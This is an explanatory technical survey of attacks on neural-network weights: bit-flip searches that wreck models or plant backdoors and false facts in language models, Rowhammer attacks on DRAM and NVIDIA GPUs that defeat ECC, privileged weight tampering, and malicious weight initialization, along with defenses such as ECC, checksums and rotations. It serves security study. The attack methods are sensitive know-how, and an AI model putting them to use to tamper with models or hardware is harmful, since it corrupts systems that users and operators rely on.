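The top bit therefore has the steepest slope within any weight. The weight 0.015 from the example is stored as 3 with a step size of 0.005. If ∂L/∂w is −2, the slope for the top bit is −128 × 0.005 × (−2) = 1.28. This slope is positive and the bit is 0, so changing the bit to 1 should raise the loss. If the bit were already 1, flipping it would lower the loss, so the attacker would leave it alone.

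A slope only predicts the effect of small changes, and a change of 0.64 is large for a weight. Measuring the loss in step 2 corrects for this. It requires one extra run of the batch per layer, which is far less computation than testing millions of bits.

Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, from 75.8% to below 0.2% by flipping 11 of its 204 million weight bits. ResNet-18 needed 13 flips and AlexNet, an older network, needed 17. These counts are medians of five runs, with all flips made in software. The attack can't push accuracy to zero because the same altered weights process every image, which leaves the network roughly as accurate as random guessing.

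The damage from a flip also depends on which layer it is in. In VGG16, another image network, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the level of chance, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues explain that an error in an early layer grows as later layers multiply it. They caution that this may not hold for every design. In ResNets, for example, the search spread its flips more evenly over the layers.

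### Choosing the wrong answer

A network that guesses at random won't stay in use for long. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, adapted the search to produce a particular wrong answer. The attacker now defines a loss that is low when the network makes the desired mistake, and the search looks for flips that lower it. For an attack that turns one class into another without disturbing the rest, the loss is

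[average of L(f(x), target label) over the source class] + [average of L(f(x), true label) over all other classes]

Three versions were tested on an 8-bit ResNet-18, with "hen" as the source class and "goose" as the target. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Goal | Flips | Attack success rate | Accuracy on all test images (69.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every image "goose" | 32.6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
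| Label hens "goose", ignore other classes | 16.7 | 100% | 32.1% |
| Label hens "goose", preserve other classes | 27.3 | 100% | 59.5% |

The third version, which Rakin and colleagues call stealthy, lowers overall accuracy by almost ten points, a drop that an owner who reran a standard test would notice. In the much smaller MobileNetV2, the same attack reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 34.0%. Larger networks seem better able to achieve both aims. The perfect success rate was also measured on few images, because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class and the search had already used 25 of the hen images. The team simulated these flips but also carried out attacks in the memory of a real computer.

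The damage shrinks if the attacker wants less. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, target a single image, or only images with a trigger. They choose all the bits together instead of one after another:

minimize λ₁ · [loss on the attacked inputs, with the target label] + λ₂ · [loss on ordinary inputs, with their true labels]

subject to at most k flipped bits

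This objective is close to that of Garg and colleagues, but it limits the number of changed bits rather than the size of each change. The exact problem is hard to solve because every bit must be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues rewrite it as an equivalent problem with continuous variables, which standard optimization methods can handle.

On an 8-bit ResNet-18, an average of 7.4 bit flips made the model assign the attacker's label to the chosen image in every trial, while accuracy on other images fell by 0.09 percentage points. The backdoor attack computes the trigger and the bits to flip together, so that both contribute to the misclassification. It achieved a 95.6% success rate with an average of 3.4 flips and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. These figures assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can flip exactly the bits they choose.

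### Searching without any images

All of these searches need realistic inputs to compute the slopes, but an attacker who has stolen or downloaded a model may not have any. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) extracts substitutes from the model itself. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale intermediate values and store the average μ and standard deviation σ that those values had during training. These statistics roughly describe the training data.

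The attacker starts with random pixels and random labels, then uses gradient descent on the pixels to minimize

λ₁ · L(f(x), label) + λ₂ · Σ over layers of (‖μ̃ − μ‖² + ‖σ̃ − σ‖²)

where μ̃ and σ̃ are the statistics that the artificial images produce. The first term makes the network recognize the assigned label, and the second makes the intermediate values look normal. The images don't resemble photographs, but they give useful slopes for the progressive bit search. When Park and colleagues skipped this optimization and used plain noise, the attack failed.

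They also repeated the original search 50 times on an 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with a different batch of real images each time. The search needed 30.3 flips on average, and some runs had not succeeded after 50 flips. Rakin and colleagues had reported 7 to 17 flips in their five runs, though with batches of 128 images instead of 64. The search is evidently sensitive to the batch. With artificial images, it needed only 8 to 11 flips, partly because the attacker can generate new images until a batch works well.

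But in that comparison, Park and colleagues used real images to decide when the attack had succeeded. When they used artificial images to make that decision too, the search stopped too early, because accuracy fell faster on artificial images than on real ones. ResNet-50 still classified 12.3% of ImageNet photos correctly after an average of 4.4 flips, which is far above chance. An attacker could make a few extra flips, but wouldn't know how many were needed.

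MobileNetV2, designed for phones, was the most fragile network. In the attack's most successful runs, one bit flip ruined it, whether the attack used real or artificial images. Some of its layers process each channel of the image separately, and the next layer mixes every channel into all of its outputs, so one badly wrong channel corrupts everything that follows. All these results come from simulated flips.

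### One flip in a language model

Large language models can fail after one or two flips, although researchers had expected their many weights and redundancy to make them more tolerant. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) report this in *TFL*, in a comparison that includes their 2025 attack, SBFA. A single flip chosen by SBFA reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 0% on tests of reading, arithmetic and trivia, with both BF16 and 8-bit weights. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek needed two flips. The 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B still answered 29% of the trivia questions correctly after one flip.

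Progressive bit search ranks bits by slope. SBFA also takes into account how far a flip would move the weight:

impact score = |∂L/∂w| · (largest permitted change from one flip)

SBFA flips a bit only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. This rule excludes jumps such as from 0.5 to 32,768, which could crash the program. It also means that the weight that ruins the model has a value that looks unremarkable.

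Computing this score for every weight in Qwen3-8B could take months, so the program sorts each layer's weights by slope first. The slope times the layer's largest possible change is an upper bound on the score. Once that bound falls below the hundredth-best score so far, the program can skip the rest of the layer.

### Planting a false fact

TFL uses the same score to make a model give false answers the attacker has chosen. Its loss is the average of −log p over the keywords of the false answer, so the rest of the sentence's wording doesn't affect the search. From the 100 best flips, the program picks one that makes the false answer more likely without much harm to the model's performance on unrelated questions or text, then repeats the search.

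Guo and colleagues targeted two facts, the first US president and the world's highest mountain. Changing both took three or four bit flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in the DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. The counts were almost the same for 8-bit and BF16 weights. The earlier finding that 8-bit networks are much harder to attack relied on extreme exponent flips, which TFL excludes. The team identified the bits in software and set up separate machines to flip them in real memory.

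Plausible errors were much easier to plant than absurd ones. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain took four flips, while two invented answers took 32. The plausible answers needed fewer flips because the model already gave them a higher probability. Their loss before the attack was 5.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 300 per keyword token, compared with 14.75, or about 1 in 2.5 million, for the invented answers.

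TFL had larger side effects than one would expect from a targeted attack. After TFL, the three 8-bit models answered 36% to 52% of the trivia questions, compared with 61% to 71% after 50 flips meant to weaken their safety training. Guo and colleagues limited the search to the last layer, which directly sets the probabilities of the next token. Searching all of Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of flips from 13 to 4, but the model then failed every arithmetic problem.

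### Reusing a flip in another model

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model. If the language model is public, an attacker can search it for bits that cause harm when flipped, then flip the bits at the same positions in the product built on it. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* with three public language models and nine vision-language models based on them. The attacker has to know which language model the product uses, but not its weights after further training.

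The study used five existing methods to select 64 bits in each language model and flipped each bit on its own. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. For vision-language models built on the same language model, it gives the results as a range.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Its vision models | Gemma-2-2B | Its vision models | Mistral-7B | Its vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
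| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |
| GDF, designed for attackers without gradients or weights | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DNL with random inputs | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| DNL without any inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bit flips that ruined Mistral-7B nearly always ruined the models built on it. Llama-2-7B seems to be an exception, but probably only because of how its language models were tested. The AttentionBreaker bits caused one severe failure in those models, compared with 64 in its vision models. The language models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and Llama-2-7B got only 47.1% right before the attack. Random guessing would get 25%, a relative drop of 47%, so even a completely broken model would rarely lose half its accuracy. The vision models answered open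 questions, where guessing doesn't help. The same AttentionBreaker bits raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000 in 61 of 64 cases.

Gemma-2-2B was harder to damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that it has fewer extreme intermediate values for a bit flip to act on, but they didn't test this. The models that broke often gave the same output, such as a line break or a blank, for most inputs after a flip. An operator could spot that without measuring accuracy. Wang and colleagues simulated all the flips and left open whether an attacker could reach these bits in a real machine.

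GDF and DNL found far fewer harmful bits than the best search with full access. However, both are designed to flip several bits together, so testing them with single flips understates what they can do.

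## Flipping bits in real memory and protecting them

The bit searches in the previous section assume that an attacker can flip any bit the search selects, and most of their results come from simulations. In real memory, only some cells flip under attack, a given cell usually flips in only one direction, and the attacker must also get the right weight into the right cell.

### How Rowhammer works

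A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which makes the cells in neighboring rows lose charge slightly faster. All cells leak charge, so the chip restores, or refreshes, every row on a fixed schedule, at least every 32 milliseconds in the graphics memory discussed below. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never reads or writes the row it corrupts, so access rules don't stop it.

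The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 for a low-power variant. A graphics card can open rows in one memory bank (a section of a chip that has one row open at a time) about 500,000 times between refreshes, so it has enough time to reach these counts.

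Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers can fill the tracker with decoy rows.

### Searching only among bits that can flip

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used Rowhammer to attack 8-bit networks on real computers. Their attacker knows the model's weights and runs an ordinary program, without special privileges, on the machine that hosts the model. The attack has three stages:

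1. Profiling: the attacker hammers memory that belongs to their own program and records which bits flip, where each one lies within its page, and in which direction it flips. (A page is a block of 4,096 bytes, the unit in which the operating system hands out memory.)
2. Search: a program ranks the model's bits by gradient, much like progressive bit search, but keeps only bits that match an entry in the record.
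3. Flipping: the attacker gets the operating system to put the chosen parts of the model into the matching weak pages, then hammers the rows next to them.

Few physical pages suit a given target bit. A page has 32,768 bits, and each could need a flip in either direction, so there are 65,536 possible requirements. Suppose each page has one weak cell on average, in a random place. An attacker who has profiled 100,000 pages, about 400 megabytes, can expect 1.5 of them to suit a given target bit. If two target bits lie in the same page of the model, one physical page has to suit both, and the expected number falls to about 0.00002. A search that ignored this could return a set of bits that ruins the model in simulation but can't be flipped in the machine. Yao and colleagues' search accounts for the layout of the weights and favors bits with many candidate pages.

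The attack could work within this restriction because a network has many different sets of bits that do damage when flipped. In 12 image and speech networks, 2 to 24 flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and the flipping took minutes. Yao and colleagues found that extra flips outside the chosen set made the damage smaller, so hammering indiscriminately would have worked less well. The flips normally don't survive a restart, because the machine reloads the correct weights from storage.

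### From main memory to graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. GPUHammer was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks, about half a gigabyte, and found eight bits that flipped.

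Eight bits would be far too few for most of the searches described so far, but the models in these tests used 16-bit floating-point weights, in which one flip of the top exponent bit can ruin the model. Each of a model's millions of weights has such a bit, and the attacker needs only one of them to land on a weak cell. Lin and colleagues report that one flip cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, and that all five models they tested lost between 56% and 80%.

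The attacker in these tests shares the card with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) is turned off. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn ECC on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

In April 2026, two teams working independently went further and gained full control of the host computer's memory (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). Their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupted the graphics card's page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach. Both attacks required the IOMMU, which limits a device's access to host memory, to be disabled, as it often is by default. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU enabled.

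ECC stopped all three attacks. They produced between 18 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, so two flips were rarely close enough together to defeat ECC.

### One, two and three flipped bits

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. In a miniature version of the usual code, a word has seven bits, at positions numbered from 1 (001 in binary) to 7 (111). Three are check bits, which the memory sets so that combining the position numbers of all the ones by exclusive-or (XOR) gives 000. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even.

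When the memory reads the word back, it repeats both calculations. Flipping a bit adds its position to the XOR result and changes whether the number of ones is even or odd:

| Flipped positions | XOR result | Number of ones | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, correctly |
| 5 and 3 | 101 XOR 011 = 110 | Even | Reports an error that it can't repair |
| 5, 3 and 7 | 110 XOR 111 = 001 | Odd | Flips position 1, which was correct |

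Memory protected by SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection) mistakes three flipped bits in a word for a single flip elsewhere in the word. It then flips a fourth bit, treats the correction as successful and returns a word with four wrong bits. SECDED works well against cosmic rays and aging chips, which seldom flip three neighboring bits at once.

NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code its cards use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from errors on an A6000 that one byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data.

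### GPUThor

GPUThor, which the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer published in August 2026, defeats this protection by producing many more flips. Earlier GPU attacks opened the rows next to the target about as often as the decoy rows. GPUThor opens the adjacent rows more often, but still uses enough decoys to evade the tracker.

The team hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. All four cards have GDDR6 memory and are from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation.

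| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Pairs within 16 bytes | Triples within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

GPUHammer's result on the A6000 corresponds to 16 flips per gigabyte. (The rates per gigabyte are projections, since four banks hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter on the others.)

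The pairs and triples matter for ECC because they show that flips have become dense enough to exceed what the code can repair, but they don't show what a card with ECC switched on will do. The team could test that only on the A6000, which it owned. It rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to enable ECC.

On the A6000 with ECC on, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across the four banks. Each bank averaged 23.5 uncorrectable errors per day of hammering, or about one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate for a single bank, 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in a day.

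After an uncorrectable error, the card normally retires the damaged row and uses a spare. The researchers bypassed row retirement during the campaign by rewriting part of the card's firmware, which an ordinary user couldn't do. An attacker without that access can use up the spares instead, because each bank has only eight. On the A6000 this took less than 18 hours, after which the card marked itself as defective.

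Crashing the card is the easiest use of the attack. On these models, each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. With an error every 1.02 hours and an assumed 0.3 hours for the reset, the card is out of service for

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time.

Lin and colleagues also took over the host computer with ECC switched on, starting from an unprivileged program. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 had flips in a suitable place for this, as did the silent corruption. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the card can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before they stop. That was long enough to gain administrator rights if the IOMMU was disabled. The silent corruption didn't stop any programs, so there was no time limit, and the takeover worked with the IOMMU enabled.

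With ECC on, preparation took about four days, whereas without it the whole attack took around a minute on each of the four cards. ECC therefore still makes the takeover much harder, even though it no longer prevents it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the experiments establish this only for the A6000.

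### Cards without any flips

The same hammering produced no flips on other hardware, including the A10, a laptop RTX 3080, several cards from the newer Ada generation, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, and the A30 with HBM2, a stacked type of memory common in data centers. The A10 and the laptop 3080 have Ampere processors, like the vulnerable cards, so an Ampere processor and GDDR6 memory don't by themselves mean that the attack works.

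These results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The team tested one gigabyte per card, using hammering designed for the memory in the A4000 to A6000. Other memory may have a different tracker that requires different decoys. The team also didn't test HBM3 or GDDR7, which many newer cards use.

Lin and colleagues argue that three flips in one block would still cause silent corruption on server cards such as the A100, because their ECC has the same basic limit. That seems right, but the team hasn't produced such flips on an A100. Server cards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that hit it, so an attacker gains much less from trying to crash the card.

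### From flipped bits to control of a model

The GPUThor experiments didn't alter any model's weights, so they don't directly show how close the attack comes to making the precise edits described in the previous section.

With ECC off, the A5000 had about 1.4 flippable bits per 4,096-byte block, slightly more than in the matching example above, while GPUHammer found about one flippable bit per 16,000 blocks of that size. A restricted search like DeepHammer's therefore looks much more plausible on a graphics card than it did in 2025. However, graphics cards can allocate memory in far larger blocks, such as the 2-megabyte ones in the takeover experiments, so a single placement has to suit more of the model at once.

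ECC memory repairs a single flip, and a pair stops the program within 10 milliseconds. A lasting change to a weight requires three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights. The faulty repair then adds a fourth flip, whose position depends on the other three. Four banks of the A6000 yielded one such case. TFL, the attack that plants false facts in language models, needed between 3 and 14 flips in the right places, and each of those flips would need its own set of three that did no other damage. One silent corruption might be enough to wreck a model, but it is far too little for an edit like TFL's.

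The takeover makes this arithmetic irrelevant, because someone who can write to all of the card's memory can set any weight to any value without hammering the weights themselves. The Toronto group obtained that kind of access but didn't use it on a model.

### Changing weights with privileged software

Eclypsium, a hardware and firmware security company, demonstrated such edits in October 2026. Its attack uses a component that already has high privileges, such as compromised firmware, a driver or the host's operating system, to change the weights after the machine has loaded them. It doesn't use Rowhammer. International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes the company's report on the resulting "integrity gap" between the verified file and the weights that produce the answers.

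*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and, in another example, advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says the attack takes under a minute, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could steer a model that writes software toward unsafe components.

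The examples show that an attacker with enough access can make targeted edits to a running model. Two answers are too few to show how reliably such edits work or how much they disturb the model's other answers, which was the weak point of several attacks in the previous section. Getting access is the hard part, and an attacker who controls the host could also change the prompts or rewrite the outgoing answers, though altered weights may be harder to notice.

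Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for checking the infrastructure of AI data centers. It also has ties to NVIDIA. It joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as joint work. According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That reply is consistent with the demonstration, because the protections depend on operators enabling them and on the attacker not having compromised the component that enforces them.

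### What protection costs

ECC uses two bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25% of the memory, which is 3 gigabytes on an A6000. It can also slow the card by up to 10%. But it stops every GPU attack that preceded GPUThor and turns most of GPUThor's dangerous flips into crashes, so it seems worth enabling on a shared card.

Operators can also watch the count of corrected errors, because hammering produces many of them. Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an alarm has to react to the first sudden rise. Stronger error-correcting codes could handle several flips per block, but they would use more memory and reduce speed. Memory that counts each row's activations would address the cause, but it requires new chips, so owners of existing cards can't add it with an update.

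Isolation limits who can access the card. The researchers advise cloud providers not to share one card among customers who don't trust each other. The Next Web points out that this conflicts with selling shared GPU time, since each customer then has to pay for a whole card. Isolation also doesn't protect customers from hostile code they run themselves, such as code in a downloaded package. Enabling the IOMMU helps protect the host in that case, but it doesn't protect against the silent corruption described above.

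Checksums can detect flipped bits in the weights. RADAR, which Jingtao Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each group in secure memory. While the model runs, the program recomputes the signatures and, if one doesn't match, sets the whole group to zero. This does little harm because most weights are already close to zero. With ten flips in ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 on average and raised accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. In simulation, it added less than 1% to the running time.

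Two bits can't distinguish every change, so flips whose effects cancel within a group can go undetected. A full cryptographic checksum detects these flips but has to read every weight. A language model that serves one request at a time also reads roughly all its weights for each token, so a check after every 1,000 tokens would add about 0.1% to the memory traffic. A damaged model could generate up to 1,000 tokens before the check caught the damage. If the attacker has the privileges that Eclypsium assumes, the checking program has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

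### Random flips and rotated weights

An attacker who can't choose which bits to flip might flip some at random. 8-bit image networks tolerate this well, as the earlier test on ResNet-18 showed. Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in such networks had no visible effect 99% of the time.

Random flips may damage language models more easily. *Rotated Robustness*, a March 2026 paper on defenses, reports that 26 of 500 trials with random flips (5.2%) were catastrophic, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 7.5%. If each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 66% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure. The rate also matters to operators with no attacker to worry about, since memory errors can happen by accident.

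The proposed defense starts from the extreme intermediate values that occur in language models. A damaged weight does the most harm when it multiplies one of these. A rotation R, a matrix that changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its length, can spread such a value out without changing the layer's result:

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

The operator stores the rotated weights WRᵀ, and the program rotates the input x as the model runs. Suppose x has 4,096 entries, one of them 100 and the rest zero. An error of 0.6 in the weight that multiplies the 100 changes the output by 60. A rotation that spreads the 100 evenly gives every entry a size of 100/√4,096, or about 1.6, so the same error changes the output by about 0.9. Rotating the inputs takes extra computation.

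Spreading values out works best for integer weights, where the number format limits how much a flip can change a weight. It can't protect a model from a flip in the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight, because dividing the effect by 64 still leaves a number much larger than anything else in the layer.

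## Initial weights arranged to make training fail

Flipping bits damages a network that has already learned its task, but an attacker can also act before training starts, while the weights are still random numbers. *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (Grosse et al., 2020) shows that the attacker doesn't need to change any of these numbers, only their order.

*Adversarial Initialization*, an earlier version of the same work by Grosse, Trost and colleagues, describes a hypothetical attack in which a competitor replaces a company's software library for training networks with a tampered one. The tampered code has access to the size of each layer, but the attacker knows nothing about the company's task or data. A network that learned nothing would make the developers suspicious, so the attacker wants one that learns slowly or badly. The developers may then decide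 the problem is harder than they expected and spend more time on it or give up.

### Sorting and crossing the weights

The attack works on two consecutive layers with weight matrices A and B, such as those in the earlier example network. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each row of A holds the weights of one first-layer neuron. The tampered code sorts the weights of A and puts the smallest ones, which are mostly negative, into the top rows. Since the inputs are never negative, the top neurons tend to compute negative sums, which ReLU turns into zeros. The bottom neurons get the large weights and stay active.

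Each column of B multiplies the output of one first-layer neuron. The code puts the large weights of B into the columns for the silent neurons, where they multiply zeros, and the small weights into the columns for the active neurons. The sums in the second layer then tend to be negative, so ReLU silences that layer too. The table follows the input (0.5, 1.0) through a network with two neurons per layer and biases of zero.

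| | Rows of A | First layer after ReLU | Rows of B | Second layer after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.1, 0.3) | 0 and 0.25 | (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.7) | 0 and 0.175 |
| Rearranged | (−0.6, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) | 0 and 0.5 | (0.5, −0.4) and (0.7, −0.2) | 0 and 0 |

The rearranged network outputs zeros for every input between 0 and 1. Its matrices contain the same numbers as before, so their mean, variance and histogram are unchanged. Training can't repair it because the gradient for every weight is zero. If a final output layer follows, only that layer's biases can still change, so the network gives the same answer to every input.

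A random draw practically never produces this arrangement. For a matrix with N weights and an even split, the probability is

((N/2)!)² / N!

which is 1 in 12,870 for a matrix with four rows and four columns. For the first layer in the main experiments, with 392 rows and 784 columns, it is one in a number with more than 92,000 digits.

Milder forms of the problem occur by accident. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a neuron dead if it outputs zero on every possible input, and a single layer of dead neurons is enough to kill the whole network. A network can also get stuck when its neurons output zero on only some of the data. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks and any two linearly separable classes. With some weights, every neuron outputs zero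 on at least half of the examples and the network already fits the others, so the gradient is zero although the loss is high. In one of the paper's examples, a small enough network will probably end up at such a point, and a large enough one will probably avoid it. The attack puts large networks into a state they would rarely reach by chance.

### How likely a neuron is to fall silent

Suppose the weights of A come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the attacker splits them in half. The smaller half is then the negative side of the curve, with mean μ_S and variance σ_S²:

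μ_S = −σ√(2/π) ≈ −0.80σ

σ_S² = σ²(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36σ²

A neuron in the top rows multiplies n of these weights by n inputs and adds the products. If the inputs have mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and the bias is zero, the sum h has approximately

mean = n · μ_x · μ_S

variance = n · (μ_S²σ_x² + σ_S²σ_x² + σ_S²μ_x²)

For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ_x is 1/2 and σ_x² is 1/12. The mean of h is then about −0.40nσ and its standard deviation about 0.42√n·σ, so the mean lies 0.96√n standard deviations below zero. Grosse and colleagues treat h as normally distributed because it is a sum of many random terms. With 4 inputs, the mean is 1.91 standard deviations below zero, and the neuron has about a 97% chance of being silent. With 16 inputs, the mean is 3.82 standard deviations below zero, and the chance is above 99.9%. The spread σ cancels out, so drawing larger or smaller weights doesn't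 change the probability.

Both figures are too low because the bell curve has a small tail above zero, whereas a sum of negative weights times non-negative inputs can't be positive. The true probability is practically 100%. The approximation is more useful for uneven splits and positive biases, where a neuron's terms can have different signs. The fully connected networks in the experiments, for example, had a bias of 0.1. For a layer with 784 inputs, the usual initialization has a σ of √(2/784), or about 0.05, so with evenly spread inputs h averages about −16 and the bias hardly matters.

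Grosse and colleagues conclude that the input data hardly influence the attack. That seems right as long as the inputs are never negative, but developers often shift inputs to average zero. Then μ_x and the mean of h are both zero, and a neuron in the top rows is active about half the time. Shifting the inputs protects only the first layer. Later layers receive the outputs of ReLU, which are never negative, so an attacker could start the attack at the second layer.

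### Leaving the network able to learn a little

A completely silent network would reveal the attack, so Grosse and colleagues weaken it in two ways. The first, soft knockout, splits the weights unevenly, placing the smallest fraction r of them in the top rows of A and the last columns of B.

This gave the attacker little control. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, every network failed to learn when r was above 0.3, and failures were still common at 0.25. At 0.2, most networks reached normal accuracy but took longer to do so. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network can recover once some of its weights can change.

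A rough calculation for the second layer shows why the outcome changes so abruptly. At r = 0.2, the smallest fifth of the weights averages −1.40σ and the rest average 0.35σ. A fifth of the first-layer neurons are silent, another fifth are active and meet small weights in B, and the remaining three fifths are active and meet large weights. If all active neurons are equally strong, the average weight that counts toward a second-layer sum, per first-layer neuron, is

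0.6 × 0.35σ − 0.2 × 1.40σ = −0.07σ

The networks had 392 neurons in the first layer, so the sum is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below zero. Each second-layer neuron therefore has about a 1.4% chance of being active, and the chance that at least one of the 49 is active is about 50%. At r = 0.25, the sum is on average about 3.7 standard deviations below zero, and the chance that at least one is active drops below 1%.

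The second variant, the shift attack, splits the weights evenly but shifts the columns of B by s positions, so the two matrices no longer cross perfectly. Grosse and colleagues say this leaves s neurons active, which would let the attacker choose how much the network can learn.

The published procedure seems incomplete, however. With a shift of 8, 8 active neurons would have positive weights into the second layer but 188 would still have negative ones, so that layer would stay inactive. The two versions of the paper also give different algorithms: one moves columns of B and the other moves rows of A. The networks in the experiments did learn, so the code presumably differs slightly from the published procedure.

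The same idea works for convolutional networks. Each filter produces a channel, an image-like grid of values, and every filter in the next layer takes all these channels as input. The attacker gives the small weights to half the filters in the first layer, which silences their channels. In the second layer, each filter gets small weights for the active channels and large weights for the silent ones. The attacker can shift the channels in as many filters as needed to let some information through.

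### Results on small image networks

For each setting, Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random seeds and compared them with 50 untampered networks from the same seeds. They used fully connected networks with about 327,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The table gives typical values for the best test accuracy a network reached during training.

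| Task | Untampered | Shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | above 98% | at most 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | above 90% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-10, shift in one filter | 65% | about 43% |
| CIFAR-10, shift in 16 filters | 65% | about 50% |

The attack also lengthened training on Fashion-MNIST by about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). On MNIST, several networks learned nothing.

The attacker has to choose s within a narrow range. With 10 active neurons on MNIST or 12 on Fashion-MNIST, the networks reached their normal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the table shows accuracies for a shift of 8, but with a shift of 4 most networks failed completely. The right value depends on how hard the task is, which the attacker doesn't know. Grosse and colleagues suggest estimating the difficulty from the size of the network, since people build larger networks for harder tasks.

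Changing the training settings did little to counter the attack. On MNIST, another learning rate raised the best accuracy from 40% to 55%, while changing the optimizer or the normal distribution used for the initial weights made little difference. Networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output is never exactly zero, needed a different attack. It makes nearly all weights tiny and a few large enough to restore the original mean and variance, so the gradients almost vanish. This attack kept accuracy on MNIST just below 70%.

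Very small networks resisted the sorting attack because their rows are too short for the randomness to average out. Grosse and colleagues tested two, one for credit decisions with 14 inputs and one for spam detection with 56. They could still harm both by searching directly for weights that keep the outputs low, and the search took less than a second. As with soft knockout, the networks then either failed completely or took longer to reach their normal accuracy.

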